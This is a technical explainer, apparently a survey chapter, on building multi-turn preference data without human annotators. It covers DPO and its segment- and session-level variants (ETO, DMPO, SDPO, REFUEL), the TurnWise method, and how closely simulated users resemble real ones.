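# Building preference data for multi-turn dialogue without human annotators

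## What a preference pair is and why several turns make labelling hard

Preference data is training material for chat models, the language models behind assistants such as ChatGPT. Each item pairs two replies or two conversations and marks one as better. Developers use these pairs late in training, when a model can already answer questions, to move it toward the answers people want. Paid annotators supplied most of the early labels. This works reasonably well when they compare two answers to one question, but it gets slow and difficult when the conversation runs over many exchanges. Researchers have since built several ways to get labels without paying people to judge.

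In an invented example, a customer tells an online shop's chat assistant that her coffee machine has not arrived, and the assistant asks for the order number. She sends it, adds that the machine is a present for a birthday party on Saturday, and asks whether the shop can sort this out. The assistant could apologise and refund the full price (reply A), or it could tell her that the courier has lost the parcel and ask whether she wants a full refund or a replacement delivered on Friday (reply B).

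A turn is one user message and the assistant's reply to it, so the choice between A and B falls in turn two. A session is the whole conversation. The context is everything before the reply being judged, which here means the complaint, the request for the order number and the customer's second message. A preference pair consists of the context and the two replies, A and B, with one marked "chosen" and the other "rejected". Pairs can also compare longer stretches of turns or two entire sessions. The labelling signal is whatever decides which side is marked "chosen".

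Reply B is better if the customer wants a coffee machine on Saturday, even though reply A looks finished and B looks like a delay. Nobody can be sure which reply is better until the customer answers.

### How a pair trains a model

A mark such as "B is better" has to become a number before a training algorithm can do anything with it. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that every reply has a hidden score, and that people pick the higher-scoring reply more reliably the wider the gap:

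$$P(\text{B beats A}) = \sigma(r_B - r_A)$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the hidden scores of the two replies in their shared context, and the left-hand side is the probability that a person prefers B. The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. If reply B scores 2 and reply A scores 1, the probability that a person prefers B under the formula is $\sigma(1)$, about 0.73. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same 0.73, because the formula uses only the difference between the scores.

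The older training method estimates the scores first. Developers build a reward model by taking a language model, adding a layer that outputs a single number, and training it to minimize $-\log \sigma(r_w - r_l)$ across all the pairs, where $r_w$ is the score of the chosen reply (the winner) and $r_l$ that of the rejected one (the loser). The chat model then learns by trial and error to write replies that score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. When people label the pairs, the procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

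Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the same goal, high reward with little drift, and worked out what the ideal model looks like for any given reward. Turned around, their equation expresses the reward through the model's own probabilities, plus a term that depends on the context alone. Both replies in a pair share a context, so that term cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. (Two conversations that have drifted apart no longer share one, which causes trouble for longer pairs.) What remains, for one pair, is the DPO loss:

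$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p_w}{q_w} - \log\frac{p_l}{q_l}\right]\right)$$

The symbols $p_w$ and $p_l$ are the probabilities that the model in training assigns to the chosen and rejected replies, given their context. A reference model, normally a frozen copy from before this stage, assigns the same two replies the probabilities $q_w$ and $q_l$. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss keeps the model close to the reference model; Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default. Training lowers the average of $L$ over all pairs.

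Small numbers make this easier to see. A reply's probability is the product of the probabilities of its words (strictly, its tokens), so it is tiny and people work with its logarithm. Suppose B is the chosen reply and training has been running for a while:

| Reply | Log-probability, reference copy | Log-probability, model in training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| B (chosen) | −40 | −35 | +5 |
| A (rejected) | −38 | −43 | −5 |

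The two changes differ by 10. Multiplying by 0.1 gives 1, and $\sigma(1)$ is 0.73, so the loss is $-\log 0.73$, or 0.31. At the start, the model and its copy were identical, so both changes were zero and the loss was $-\log 0.5$, or 0.69. The copy gave A a higher probability than B, but this didn't affect the loss, which depends only on how the model's probabilities have changed from the copy's.

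Each training step raises the probability of the chosen reply and lowers that of the rejected one. The update is weighted by how badly the model currently has the order wrong. In the example, this weight has fallen from 0.5 at the start to 0.27. If the pair had been labelled the wrong way round, the same probabilities would give a loss of 1.31 and a weight of 0.73, so the mislabelled pair would have nearly three times the weight of the correctly labelled one.

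Some automatic labels are always wrong, and the share that are wrong is called label noise. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes DPO as highly sensitive to this noise, whereas a separate reward model tends to smooth out some of the errors. The survey also notes that DPO treats a reply as one block, so a single mistake in a long chain of reasoning counts against the entire output. This problem must be worse when the block is a ten-turn session.

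### How people usually label

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Anthropic, 2022) describes an early and much-copied procedure. A crowdworker chatted with a model about anything she liked. At each model turn she saw two replies, picked the more helpful one, and continued from there. A typical conversation gave about four comparisons. The core dataset held 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 from sessions in which workers tried to provoke the model and picked the more harmful reply.

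In that set-up the judge is also the user, so she at least knows what she wanted. Later projects often split the two roles. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which describes an NVIDIA dataset of about 40,000 samples, used prompts that other people had typed to chatbots. Three to five annotators read each context, capped at 2,000 words, and compared two candidate replies to its last message. They rated the pair on a six-step scale from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better" and justified the rating in a sentence or two. The team averaged the three closest ratings, but discarded the sample if those three lay more than two steps apart. More than 6,400 annotators took part.

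In both procedures, the annotator sees a history and ranks candidates for only the next assistant reply. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) observe in *MUSIC* that the widely used datasets consist mostly of single-turn pairs, or of longer conversations in which the two sides differ only at the end. One exception is *InterMT* (2025), a dataset of conversations mixing text and images. Its annotators gave preferences both for each turn and for the whole conversation, making 32,459 annotations in all.

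### What goes wrong over several turns

Chat models seem to need help with longer conversations. In *TurnWise*, Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4.1 to judge a model's reply at the end of a conversation of up to eight user messages against the same model's reply to the same request without the earlier messages. Nine of the ten models did worse in the conversation, including GPT-5.2, whose in-conversation replies had a win rate of 47.6%. The team notes that open training recipes still rely mainly on single-turn data.

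One reason for the shortage is reading time. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), a study with 21 evaluators, one judgement of helpfulness or harmlessness took a little under a minute on average. Comparing conversations takes longer. The team behind *Educators' Perceptions of Large Language Models as Tutors* (2025) wanted annotators to choose between pairs of tutoring dialogues, some of them 60 turns long. Internal tests showed people scrolling back and forth and taking far longer over the long ones, so the researchers cut every dialogue to five turns. Even then they budgeted 45 to 60 minutes for 30 pairs, which comes to between one and a half and two minutes each. (Their annotators judged each pair on several criteria, so the two figures are not strictly comparable.)

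Other projects have also found long dialogues hard to label. Participants in *AttuneBench* (2026), a test of emotional intelligence in chat models, had to label every turn as they went, and only 38 of the 200 conversations got past six turns. The paper attributes this directly to the labelling burden, though participants also tagged moods and drafted ideal replies, which is much more work than choosing the better of two replies. *Enhancing the Preference Extractor in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025), from Huawei, repackaged long dialogues as single turns with a summary of earlier preferences. In a comparison of annotators' efficiency, the new format had a win rate 28.4% higher than the original. Those annotators were recording what users liked, so the result is relevant to reading effort but is weak evidence about judging pairs.

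This evidence shows that teams respond to the problem by shortening the conversations, though it doesn't establish precisely how labelling time varies with conversation length. The resulting data covers few of the situations where length matters. For example, a tutoring dialogue that stops at turn five may well end before the student has solved anything.

The value of a reply may also show only later in the conversation, a difficulty that more reading time would not solve. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Lang, Calandriello and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a seller who opens with too high a price. The offer looks bad on its own, but it may be a sensible part of a plan to end on a good price. The paper makes the same point about a chatbot that asks for details before answering. A rater cannot easily tell whether the question was worth asking without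 seeing how the user responds and how the chatbot uses the response.

Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that using annotators who see only the history has shaped the assistants people use. Such annotators will tend to favour a complete answer that presumes too much over a clarifying question, and models trained on their choices learn to guess what the user meant. Zhang, Knox and Choi are speculating about commercial models, whose training data is not public. But the mechanism is plausible, since an annotator shown the coffee-machine case would have good reason to mark the refund as chosen.

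One remedy is to judge the whole session once it is over, as Lang and colleagues argue, because only the full conversation shows whether it reached its goal. But two sessions can differ in many places. If we start twice from the customer's second message, once with the refund and once with the question, her third message will already be different. By turn five, the session that began with the question, the better reply, may also contain a wrong delivery date. The annotator must then choose a single label that weighs a good turn two against a bad turn four, and also accounts for problems that span several turns, such as the assistant contradicting itself. The training algorithm receives only that label and must work out which turns were responsible for it, a problem known as credit assignment.

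### What "automatic" means

A pair counts as automatic here when nobody is paid to judge it, even if people produced some of the data behind it. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Preference*, built pairs from call-centre records at FinVolution, a Chinese financial technology company, and the replies on both sides of each pair came from what human staff said in those calls. Zhang and colleagues labelled their pairs with simulated users, and took the answer each user had in mind from existing question-answering datasets in which several annotators had answered each question. Graf and colleagues took their starting prompts from a collection of real users' chats.

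The human work has often already been done for another purpose, so the dataset builder gets it free. Call records cost FinVolution almost nothing extra because it already runs a call centre. A developer without one would have to find conversations and their outcomes elsewhere.

### History: from human to AI feedback

Labelling by model took hold in December 2022, when *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) replaced half of Anthropic's human labelling. People still compared replies for helpfulness (135,296 comparisons), while a language model compared them for harmlessness (182,831). For each pair, the model received one of 16 written principles and a multiple-choice question about which reply fitted it better, and the probabilities it gave to the two options became the label. Ten months later, *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) used no human labels. It collected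 63,967 instructions, drew four replies to each from a pool of 17 models, and had GPT-4 score every reply from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, which yielded 340,025 pairs. The survey *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025) describes how researchers then extended preference training from single replies to whole conversations. Human labelling also continued, for example with NVIDIA's 6,400 annotators.

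### The five labelling signals

Builders of automatic pairs have five kinds of signal to choose from:

- With recorded outcomes, the mark comes from something that happened after the conversation, as when Gao and colleagues checked whether a customer logged in to the company's app after a marketing call.
- With users' reactions, the user's next message supplies the mark, so that thanks count in favour of the reply just before and a repeated complaint counts against it.
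- With simulated continuations, a language model plays the user and carries the conversation on from each candidate reply for a few steps, and the candidate whose branch scores best wins, as in *Preference Tree Optimization* (2026).
- With a model judge, a language model reads the candidates and scores or compares them directly, as GPT-4 did for UltraFeedback.
- With deliberately worsened replies, the builder handicaps one side and so knows the mark in advance, as when Li and colleagues slipped the assistant altered instructions at every turn of the conversation they meant to reject.

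These methods overlap, since something still has to score how a simulated continuation ended. *Preference Tree Optimization* uses a separate evaluator for this. Graf and colleagues had a weaker model write the rejected replies and a stronger one write the chosen replies. They paired the 0.6-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3 with the 32-billion version, and GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4.1. They added 20,000 synthetic conversations to the preference data for Olmo 3 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and its win rate against its own single-turn replies rose from 35.0% to 44.2%. GPT-4.1 wrote some of the chosen replies and also judged the test, but any bias toward its own style should largely cancel out because the test compares Olmo with itself.

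## Choosing what to compare: one reply, a stretch of turns or a whole conversation

Before labeling a pair, the builder has to decide whether each side will be a single reply, a segment (a stretch of consecutive turns) or a whole session. The choice matters because DPO raises the probability of everything on the chosen side and lowers it for everything on the rejected side, including replies that had nothing to do with the outcome.

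### One failed negotiation, three possible pairs

Suppose a chat assistant is selling a used bicycle for an owner who is asking €250 and wants at least €200. In turns 1 and 2, the buyer asks whether the bicycle is still available and what condition it is in, and the assistant answers both questions well. In turn 3, the buyer offers €150 and the assistant makes the mistake of dropping straight to €170. In turn 4, the buyer offers €160 and the assistant accepts. In turns 5 and 6, they agree on the collection time and address.

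The builder can go back to the €150 offer and let the assistant try again. This time it holds at €240 and mentions the new tyres, the buyer goes up to €205, and the assistant accepts. Or the builder can start a new session, which might end at €220 after five turns, with a simulated buyer who happened to open at €200.

| Unit | What both sides share | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reply | Turns 1–2 and the €150 offer | The reply holding at €240 | The reply dropping to €170 |
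| Segment | Turns 1–2 and the €150 offer | New turns 3–4, sold for €205 | Old turns 3–4, sold for €160 |
| Session | Only the owner's instructions | All five turns of the new session, sold for €220 | All six turns of the failed session |

A builder who uses the reply pair assumes that one reply made the difference and that the rest of the conversation will go well once that reply is right. The pair teaches the assistant to hold its price, but not what to do when the buyer then offers €205. The segment pair includes that follow-up, but the builder has to know where the trouble started and ended.

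Using the session pair doesn't require locating the mistake, but it puts the sensible replies in turns 1, 2, 5 and 6 on the rejected side. Some of the harm probably cancels out because the chosen session contains a similar greeting and a similar address, but the rest adds noise. The buyer also opened €50 higher in the new session, so the assistant may have sold for €220 without haggling any better than before.

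### Whole sessions: ETO and DMPO

Session pairs are common in work on agents, which are language models that carry out a task through a series of actions. In *Trial and Error*, Song, Yin and colleagues (2024) trained agents on such pairs using exploration-based trajectory optimization (ETO). They first fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on expert records of tasks such as finding a product on a simulated shopping site. The model then attempted the same tasks, and the site scored each attempt from 0 to 1. The team paired each attempt with the expert's record, labelled the higher-scoring one as chosen, and dropped ties. They then trained the model with DPO, multiplying together the probabilities of all the agent's actions and leaving out the site's responses. The average reward on the shopping tasks rose from 0.631 to 0.674.

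Song and colleagues also tried pairs of single actions. With the same training settings, the reward fell to 0.083. Gentler settings raised it to 0.628, still slightly below where it started, and a mixture of both kinds of pair reached 0.643. They suspect the labels were at fault, because they had judged each action by the final reward of one attempt, a poor estimate of the action's value. So comparing smaller units is only better if the labels are precise enough to judge them.

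The paper acknowledges a weakness in its session pairs, which treat the agent as wrong from its first action. It suggests that GPT-4 could find the action where the agent actually went wrong.

Ordinary DPO also relies on the two replies sharing a context $h$, which makes the term $\beta \log Z(h)$ cancel. Here $Z$, the partition function, is the number that makes the ideal model's probabilities add up to one. A session has one such term for each reply, and the two sessions have different contexts from turn 2 onwards, so the terms no longer cancel.

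Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents*, got around part of this by changing what the training penalty holds in place. Ordinary DPO keeps the model's replies close to the reference model's in each context. Their method, DMPO, instead constrains the occupancy measure $d(h,y)$, roughly how often a model ends up in context $h$ and then gives reply $y$, with later turns counting for less. This is a single distribution over all combinations of context and reply, so it has a single $Z$. The reward for one reply becomes

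$$r(h,y) = \beta \log \frac{d^*(h,y)}{d_{\text{ref}}(h,y)} + \beta \log Z$$

where $d^*$ belongs to the ideal model and $d_{\text{ref}}$ to the reference model. Now add up the rewards for the $n_w$ replies on the chosen side and subtract those for the $n_l$ replies on the rejected side. What remains of the last term is $(n_w - n_l)\,\beta \log Z$. The bicycle sessions have five and six replies, so one $\beta \log Z$ is left over. DMPO removes it by scaling each side's total according to its length. The finished loss also gives early replies more weight than late ones.

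In the paper's test on cleaned data, DMPO scored 0.701 on the shopping tasks against 0.698 for ETO, and 0.724 against 0.685 on simulated science experiments of a familiar type. But Song and colleagues had reported 0.738 for ETO on the same science tasks with the same base model, so the bigger gain may come from a weaker rerun of ETO. The evidence on length is more convincing, because performance fell quickly with plain DPO as the rejected sessions got longer but held up with DMPO. Shi and colleagues concede that no loss can, in general, exactly optimize the multi-turn goal when the other side responds unpredictably, and they offer DMPO as a good approximation.

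### Cutting out the decisive stretch: SDPO

Ma, Kong and colleagues (2025) roughly followed Song and colleagues' suggestion in *SDPO*. Their method, segment-level direct preference optimization, uses a language model to find the mistake and then trains only on the stretch of turns around it. They tested it in SOTOPIA, a simulated environment where two characters with private goals talk to each other, for example to negotiate or plan something together. A judge rates each character from 0 to 10 on reaching its goal and from −5 to 5 on its relationship with the other character.

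The team first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on conversations by GPT-4-turbo. The resulting model then talked to a copy of itself and to GPT-4o in 310 training scenarios, and the pairs came out of those conversations in five steps:

1. Any session where the model scored below 7 on its goal counts as a possible failure.
2. GPT-4o reads the failed session and picks out the faulty message, meaning one that mattered for the goal and left room for improvement.
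3. The model restarts from just before that message and plays out five complete sessions. The best one stays, with goal scores counting before relationship scores. If it beats the failed session on neither score, the builder drops the case.
4. GPT-4o compares the two sessions and selects the part of the better one, beginning at the replaced message, that made the difference.
5. The builder cuts a segment of the same length from the failed session, beginning at the faulty message.

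The conference version of *SDPO* (Kong, Ma and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which Isabelle wants to persuade Amara to go camping, but Amara would rather stay in town. Amara suggests a local park. Isabelle responds by proposing a nearby campsite, fails to persuade her, and ends up planning a hotel weekend, for a goal score of 2. GPT-4o identifies the campsite message as the error. In the best restart, Isabelle accepts the park and suggests a single easy night of camping for later, and Amara becomes curious. That session counts as "chosen" only because it is better than the original; its score of 6 would still have been a failure in step 1.

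The full procedure produced 1,019 pairs. Ma and colleagues count each message as a turn, so a segment of three "turns" contains two of the model's replies and one message from its partner. Segments of this length made up 89% of the data. In 845 of the pairs, GPT-4o's choice also cut at least two messages off the end of the better session. This trimming is meant to leave out pleasantries and other messages that have little to do with the goal.

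For one pair, the SDPO loss is

$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \sum_{t=e}^{e+n-1}\left[\log\frac{p_{w,t}}{q_{w,t}} - \log\frac{p_{l,t}}{q_{l,t}}\right]\right)$$

$t$ indexes the model's own replies, $e$ is the index of the faulty one, and $n$ is the number of replies in each segment. The other symbols mean the same as in the DPO loss. The partner's messages appear in the contexts but not in the sum. When $n=1$, this is the ordinary DPO loss.

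When both segments contain the same number of replies, the leftover term $(n_w - n_l)\,\beta \log Z$ is zero, so DMPO's scaling is unnecessary. This is rarely possible with full sessions, since one conversation usually ends sooner than the other.

One step in the derivation looks wrong, though. The occupancy measure of a late reply includes the probabilities of all the replies before it. If we substitute it into the sum, the first reply in a segment of $n$ replies counts $n$ times, the second $n-1$ times, and the last only once, but the published loss counts each reply once. In a segment with two replies, the first, faulty reply should therefore have twice the weight of the second. $Z$ still cancels, but the equal weights are a practical choice that doesn't follow from the theory. The loss also has the limitation that Shi and colleagues admitted for DMPO.

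### Results on SOTOPIA

Ma and colleagues tested each trained model with three partners: a copy of itself, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. The averages below combine goal and relationship scores, which use different scales, so they are useful for little besides ranking the methods.

| Training of Llama-3.1-8B | Unit | All scenarios | Hard scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of GPT-4-turbo only | None | 5.16 | 3.86 |
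| plus DPO | One reply | 5.34 | 4.23 |
| plus DMPO | Session | 5.43 | 4.11 |
| plus ETO | Session | 5.45 | 4.20 |
| plus SDPO | Segment | 5.63 | 4.44 |

Training the small model further to imitate only the better sessions raised its score to just 5.17, the same as GPT-4o's average on the full set, so most of the gain seems to require the rejected sessions too. SDPO leads ETO by more when the model talks to itself (a goal score of 8.56 against 8.29) than when it talks to GPT-4o (8.13 against 8.02). These figures come from a single test run, although the team says that scores barely changed between runs, and SDPO also came first when they repeated the experiment with a Mistral model. On the hard scenarios, both session methods did slightly worse than training on single replies.

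The main comparison changes several things at once, because ETO and DMPO used new sessions sampled from the beginning. A second experiment varied only the length of the segments. With GPT-4o as the partner, training on one-message segments gave a goal score of 7.80, compared with 8.10 for three messages and 8.09 for five. Letting GPT-4o choose the length gave 8.13, and training on everything from the faulty message to the end gave 7.97. Including follow-up messages therefore raised the score, but continuing to the end of the conversation lost some of that gain. Ma and colleagues also found that training on the first reply alone hardly affected how strongly the model favoured the better replies later in the segment.

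Training on segments of unequal length gave poor results. The model could no longer hold a conversation after training with three rejected messages against one chosen, or five against three. Longer chosen segments only lowered the scores. Ma and colleagues take these results as support for their argument about $Z$, but the collapse may have a simpler cause. Training can keep lowering the loss by making the extra rejected replies less and less probable, since log-probability has no lower limit. Extra chosen replies are safer because a probability cannot go above one.

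### How much depends on GPT-4o

GPT-4o found the faults, chose the segments, and was one of the conversation partners in both training and testing. It also scored the sessions. If it happens to like a certain style of negotiating, the pairs will teach that style and the test will then reward it. All the trained models faced the same scorer, which makes the ranking more believable than the scores themselves. But SDPO and single-reply DPO both trained on the mistakes that GPT-4o had located, whereas ETO and DMPO had no such help. (The known biases of model judges are a topic for a later section.)

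Three of the researchers checked GPT-4o's work on 40 random pairs. On average, they judged 27.3 of its fault locations correct, 10.7 ambiguous and 2.0 incorrect. For its choice of segment, the averages were 25.0, 13.3 and 1.7. They mostly used "ambiguous" when a choice looked reasonable but they could not tell whether it was the best one. This is a small check by people who designed the method, and it doesn't cover GPT-4o's scores. For those, the paper relies on evidence that GPT-4o's goal and relationship ratings agree closely with human ones.

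All the preference methods also made the model wordier than imitation training alone did. Ma and colleagues argue that a good social strategy takes more words, which is plausible for negotiation. When they stopped SDPO's conversations after ten turns to compare methods at similar total lengths, SDPO still beat the other multi-turn methods, so length is less likely to explain its whole lead. The comparison doesn't show whether people would have preferred the longer replies.

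### What a shared starting point buys

A shared context also helps with credit assignment. Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Regressing the Relative Future*, considered two sessions that split at some turn and run to the end, where only the finished sessions get a score. They write $Q(h,y)$ for the final score to expect if the model gives reply $y$ in context $h$ and then carries on as usual. For replies A and B in the same context,

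$$\mathbb{E}[R_B - R_A] = Q(h,B) - Q(h,A)$$

where $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the final scores of one session continued from each reply, and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over many such pairs of sessions. On average, then, the difference between two endings equals the difference in value between the two replies at the split, however much the later turns vary. This does not work for sessions that have already drifted apart. As *RTPO* (2026) points out, comparing their final scores mixes the value of a reply with whatever happened before it and with luck afterwards.

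The equation holds only on average, but SDPO uses the best of five restarts instead of their average. Suppose GPT-4o flags a reply that was in fact fine, so that the original session and the five restarts all had the same chance of going well. Ignoring ties, one of the restarts would score highest five times out of six, and the builder would then reject a good reply. The actual rate would be higher, because the original session was selected for its low score. Luck in how the partner responds can therefore produce wrong labels in segment pairs as well as session pairs. Playing out several endings from each reply and comparing the averages would help, but it would require generating more dialogue.

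REFUEL, the method that Gao, Zhan and colleagues built on their equation, picks a turn at random, samples two replies there, continues both conversations to the end and trains on the difference in scores. They tried it on Llama-3-8B in five-turn conversations with a simulated user, and GPT-4 compared the results with those of the original model. REFUEL's win rate averaged 56.6%, compared with 54.2% for a similar method that also trained on the model's own conversations but compared only final replies.

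Looking ahead did not always help. In another test, where the user's questions came from a fixed list, a version that looked ahead from contexts in an existing dataset won 34.4% of comparisons, against 70.4% for the version trained on last replies. REFUEL, which used contexts from its own conversations, won 79.6%.

*Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* gives a different reason for comparing whole sessions. Comparing replies within a shared context can show which is best on the current path, but not whether another path would have been better. In the paper's experiment, a small model played a teacher, and a language model judged its conversations with a simulated student. The version trained on session preferences beat the version trained on reply preferences in 60% of comparisons. It also won 59% against a version whose reply labels came from continuing the conversation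 to its end after each option.

This result seems to contradict SDPO's, but the training was very different. The teacher model kept generating new sessions as it learned, and a second network learned to estimate at each turn how well the conversation was going, so errors in credit assignment could average out. DPO on a fixed set of session pairs has neither, so it is more affected by good replies that happen to be in rejected sessions and bad replies that happen to be in chosen ones.

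### Which unit to use

Comparing single replies is enough when the fault is in one reply, such as a wrong fact or a hasty refund where the assistant should have asked a question. The label can still come from what happens later in the conversation. These pairs work with ordinary DPO, and someone can check a pair by reading one context and two replies. They are less useful for teaching skills where the follow-up matters as much as the first reply.

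Negotiation, tutoring and emotional support are better suited to comparing segments. *Affective Flow Language Model for Emotional Support Conversation* (2026) notes that the effect of a suggestion or clarification may appear only several turns later. *DynSess* (2026) applies the idea to role-play. A judge picks between multi-turn continuations of the same context, and the loss covers only the character's words. Gao, Sun and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument for agents in *Solving the Granularity Mismatch*. With few continuations per action, labels for single actions are noisy, while labels for complete attempts are stable but coarse. They therefore add pairs of segments built around subtasks, such as fetching an apple from the fridge, and keep both segments in a pair the same length.

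To compare segments, the builder must be able to restart the conversation partway through, which is easy with a simulated user but impossible with a real customer who has left. The builder also needs a way to choose the restarting point. *MICA* (2026) explains that trying alternatives at every turn soon becomes impractical. Five options at each of six turns would already produce 15,625 different endings. SDPO avoids this by asking GPT-4o to pick one turn, while REFUEL picks one at random. Random selection wastes effort on harmless turns, but it doesn't depend on a judge correctly guessing where the conversation went wrong.

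Comparing whole sessions makes sense when the outcome is trustworthy but nobody can restart the session or say which turn decided it. *LiteCoder-Terminal* (2026) used DMPO with session pairs for command-line agents, where automatic tests score the finished job. Whole sessions also suit faults that are spread throughout, as when a builder deliberately worsens every turn on one side or an assistant slowly loses track of what the user asked for. If the conversation partners are simulated, the builder should at least give them the same instructions on both sides and run more than one session for each side. Otherwise, in a bicycle sale for example, the label could depend on which side happened to get a generous buyer.

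## Getting the conversations and the candidate replies

After deciding what to compare, the builder needs conversations and at least two candidate replies or continuations for each. The conversations usually come from one of four sources. The first is logs of real use. The second is self-talk, in which one language model writes both sides. The third is a user simulator, which plays the user separately from the assistant and has its own instructions, normally including a goal that the assistant cannot see. The fourth is stacked prompts, in which a model writes several user messages independently of each other and the builder joins them into one conversation.

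| Source | Cost | What it leaves out | How its faults show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs | Little beyond cleaning, if the logs exist | The user's goal, and her response to any other reply | Near-duplicates, one-message chats, replies from old models |
| Self-talk | A model call for every message | A user who knows or wants something the assistant doesn't | Both sides sound like assistants, and the topic drifts |
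| User simulator | The same, plus training for the better ones | Impatience, vagueness, people who give up | Long, polite messages that give everything away |
| Stacked prompts | Less, since no user message has to wait for a reply | Any reaction to what the assistant wrote | Abrupt or repetitive messages, questions left hanging |

### Logs of real conversations

Many of the projects below use WildChat, a public collection of people's conversations with OpenAI's chatbots. Cleaning can remove much of it. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (Gul, Laban and colleagues, 2026) started with 3,199,860 conversations and kept 199,249, about 6%, after filtering that included dropping every chat with only one user message. *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) used an earlier version of the collection and removed a fifth of its 478,498 English conversations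 as near-duplicates.

Logs also rarely record what the user was trying to do, so Naous and colleagues had GPT-4o read each conversation and guess. The assistant's replies in a log come from whatever model was running at the time. In the one-million-conversation version of WildChat, those models were GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. A newer model's replies would seldom lead to the same situations, which may partly explain why REFUEL did better with contexts from its own conversations.

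### TurnWise: stacking prompts around an old question

Graf and colleagues wanted longer conversations without the expense of a simulated user. Their method, TurnWise, builds each one backwards from a single request, the seed:

1. Pick a seed from existing training data. The team used WildChat prompts of at least 15 characters.
2. Have GPT-4.1 write other user messages from the seed alone. Some are paraphrases, as if the user were unhappy with the first answer and trying again. Others are related questions, as if she were exploring the topic.
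3. Stack these messages, with an assistant's reply after each one.
4. Put the seed last, so that the conversation has between two and eight user messages.

Suppose the seed is "Write an email asking my landlord to fix the boiler". In the stacked conversation, the user might first ask how long landlords have to make repairs, then how to heat a flat without a boiler, and then request the email. If the original dataset has two candidate emails with one marked as chosen, the builder can attach that pair to the end of the new conversation. The request still makes sense on its own, so the chosen email should still be the better one.

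This assumption is usually safe with related questions but less so with paraphrases. If the assistant has already written two versions of the email, a third in the same style may no longer be the best reply, even if it won the original comparison. TurnWise also cannot produce conversations in which a user message depends on an assistant reply, so its users never correct the assistant or answer its questions, and the coffee-machine case could not occur.

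Graf and colleagues compared their conversations with self-talk in which the user amended an instruction, asked for clarification or built on something the assistant had written. The table gives Olmo 3 7B's win rate against its own single-turn replies after training on each kind of extra data:

| Extra data | Imitation training | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.1% | 35.0% |
| 10,000 TurnWise conversations | 42.9% | 41.2% |
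| 10,000, mixed with self-talk | 41.9% | 40.9% |
| 20,000, mixed with self-talk | 42.7% | 44.2% |

TurnWise alone beats the mixture at the same size, but only by a point or less in single test runs. The team did not test self-talk alone. The test conversations are also structured like the TurnWise data, with self-contained related questions and the seed at the end, so any resulting bias should favour TurnWise.

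A second experiment used the mixed conversations cut to one turn each. DPO on these raised the win rate from 35.0% to 38.9%, about two thirds of the gain from the full-length versions, so much of the benefit seems to come from extra chat data of any length. DPO had a clear advantage over imitation on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Training on 10,000 TurnWise conversations lowered the imitation-trained model's score from 66.7 to 61.4 but left the DPO model's almost unchanged.

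The gap between single-turn and multi-turn ability also appears when replies are compared with an outside model's. Graf and colleagues compared each model's replies with GPT-4's answers to the same requests given without a preceding conversation. Olmo 3.1 32B won 60.1% of the time when it also saw only the request, and 52.4% when the request came at the end of a conversation. GPT-5 Chat's win rate fell from 88.5% to 83.5%. Some models barely changed, and Llama 3.1 8B improved slightly, so the size of the gap depends a good deal on how a model was trained.

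### How closely simulated users resemble people

The usual way to get a user who reacts to the assistant's replies is to have a chat model play one, but chat models don't write like real customers. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in 165 airline and retail tasks that normally use a simulator. About 29% of the people's messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. People were polite in 15% of their messages and GPT-4o in 49%. Simulators also tended to give a full name, email address and order number at once, where a person might write only that she needed help with a return. The same service agent completed 63.6% of the tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators.

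Better prompts do little to make simulated users write like real ones. *AutoSim* (2026), a study of conversational search, found that simulated users wrote 37.5 words per message, against 12.8 for real users. The team tried a terse instruction, examples of real messages and repeated revision of the prompt, but a classifier could still tell real sessions from simulated ones, scoring at least 0.85 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

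A stronger chat model is not necessarily a better simulator either. Naous and colleagues tested simulators in conversations where the user asked a multiple-choice question and the assistant, unsure, asked the user for the answer. A user who wanted to know the answer would not have it, so the simulator should not supply it. GPT-4o stayed in character in only 39% of these tests, compared with 80% for the smaller GPT-4o-mini. The failures apparently come from training these models to answer questions.

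Real users also differ from one another, so a simulator may match some groups better than others. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared an agent's success rate with simulated customers to its success rate with people, across six levels of task difficulty. The average difference was 11.7 percentage points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Part of each figure is probably noise, because the team used only five simulated runs to sort tasks into levels. But both groups faced the same levels, so this noise can't easily explain why the difference was larger for speakers of African American Vernacular English.

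### Simulators trained on real users

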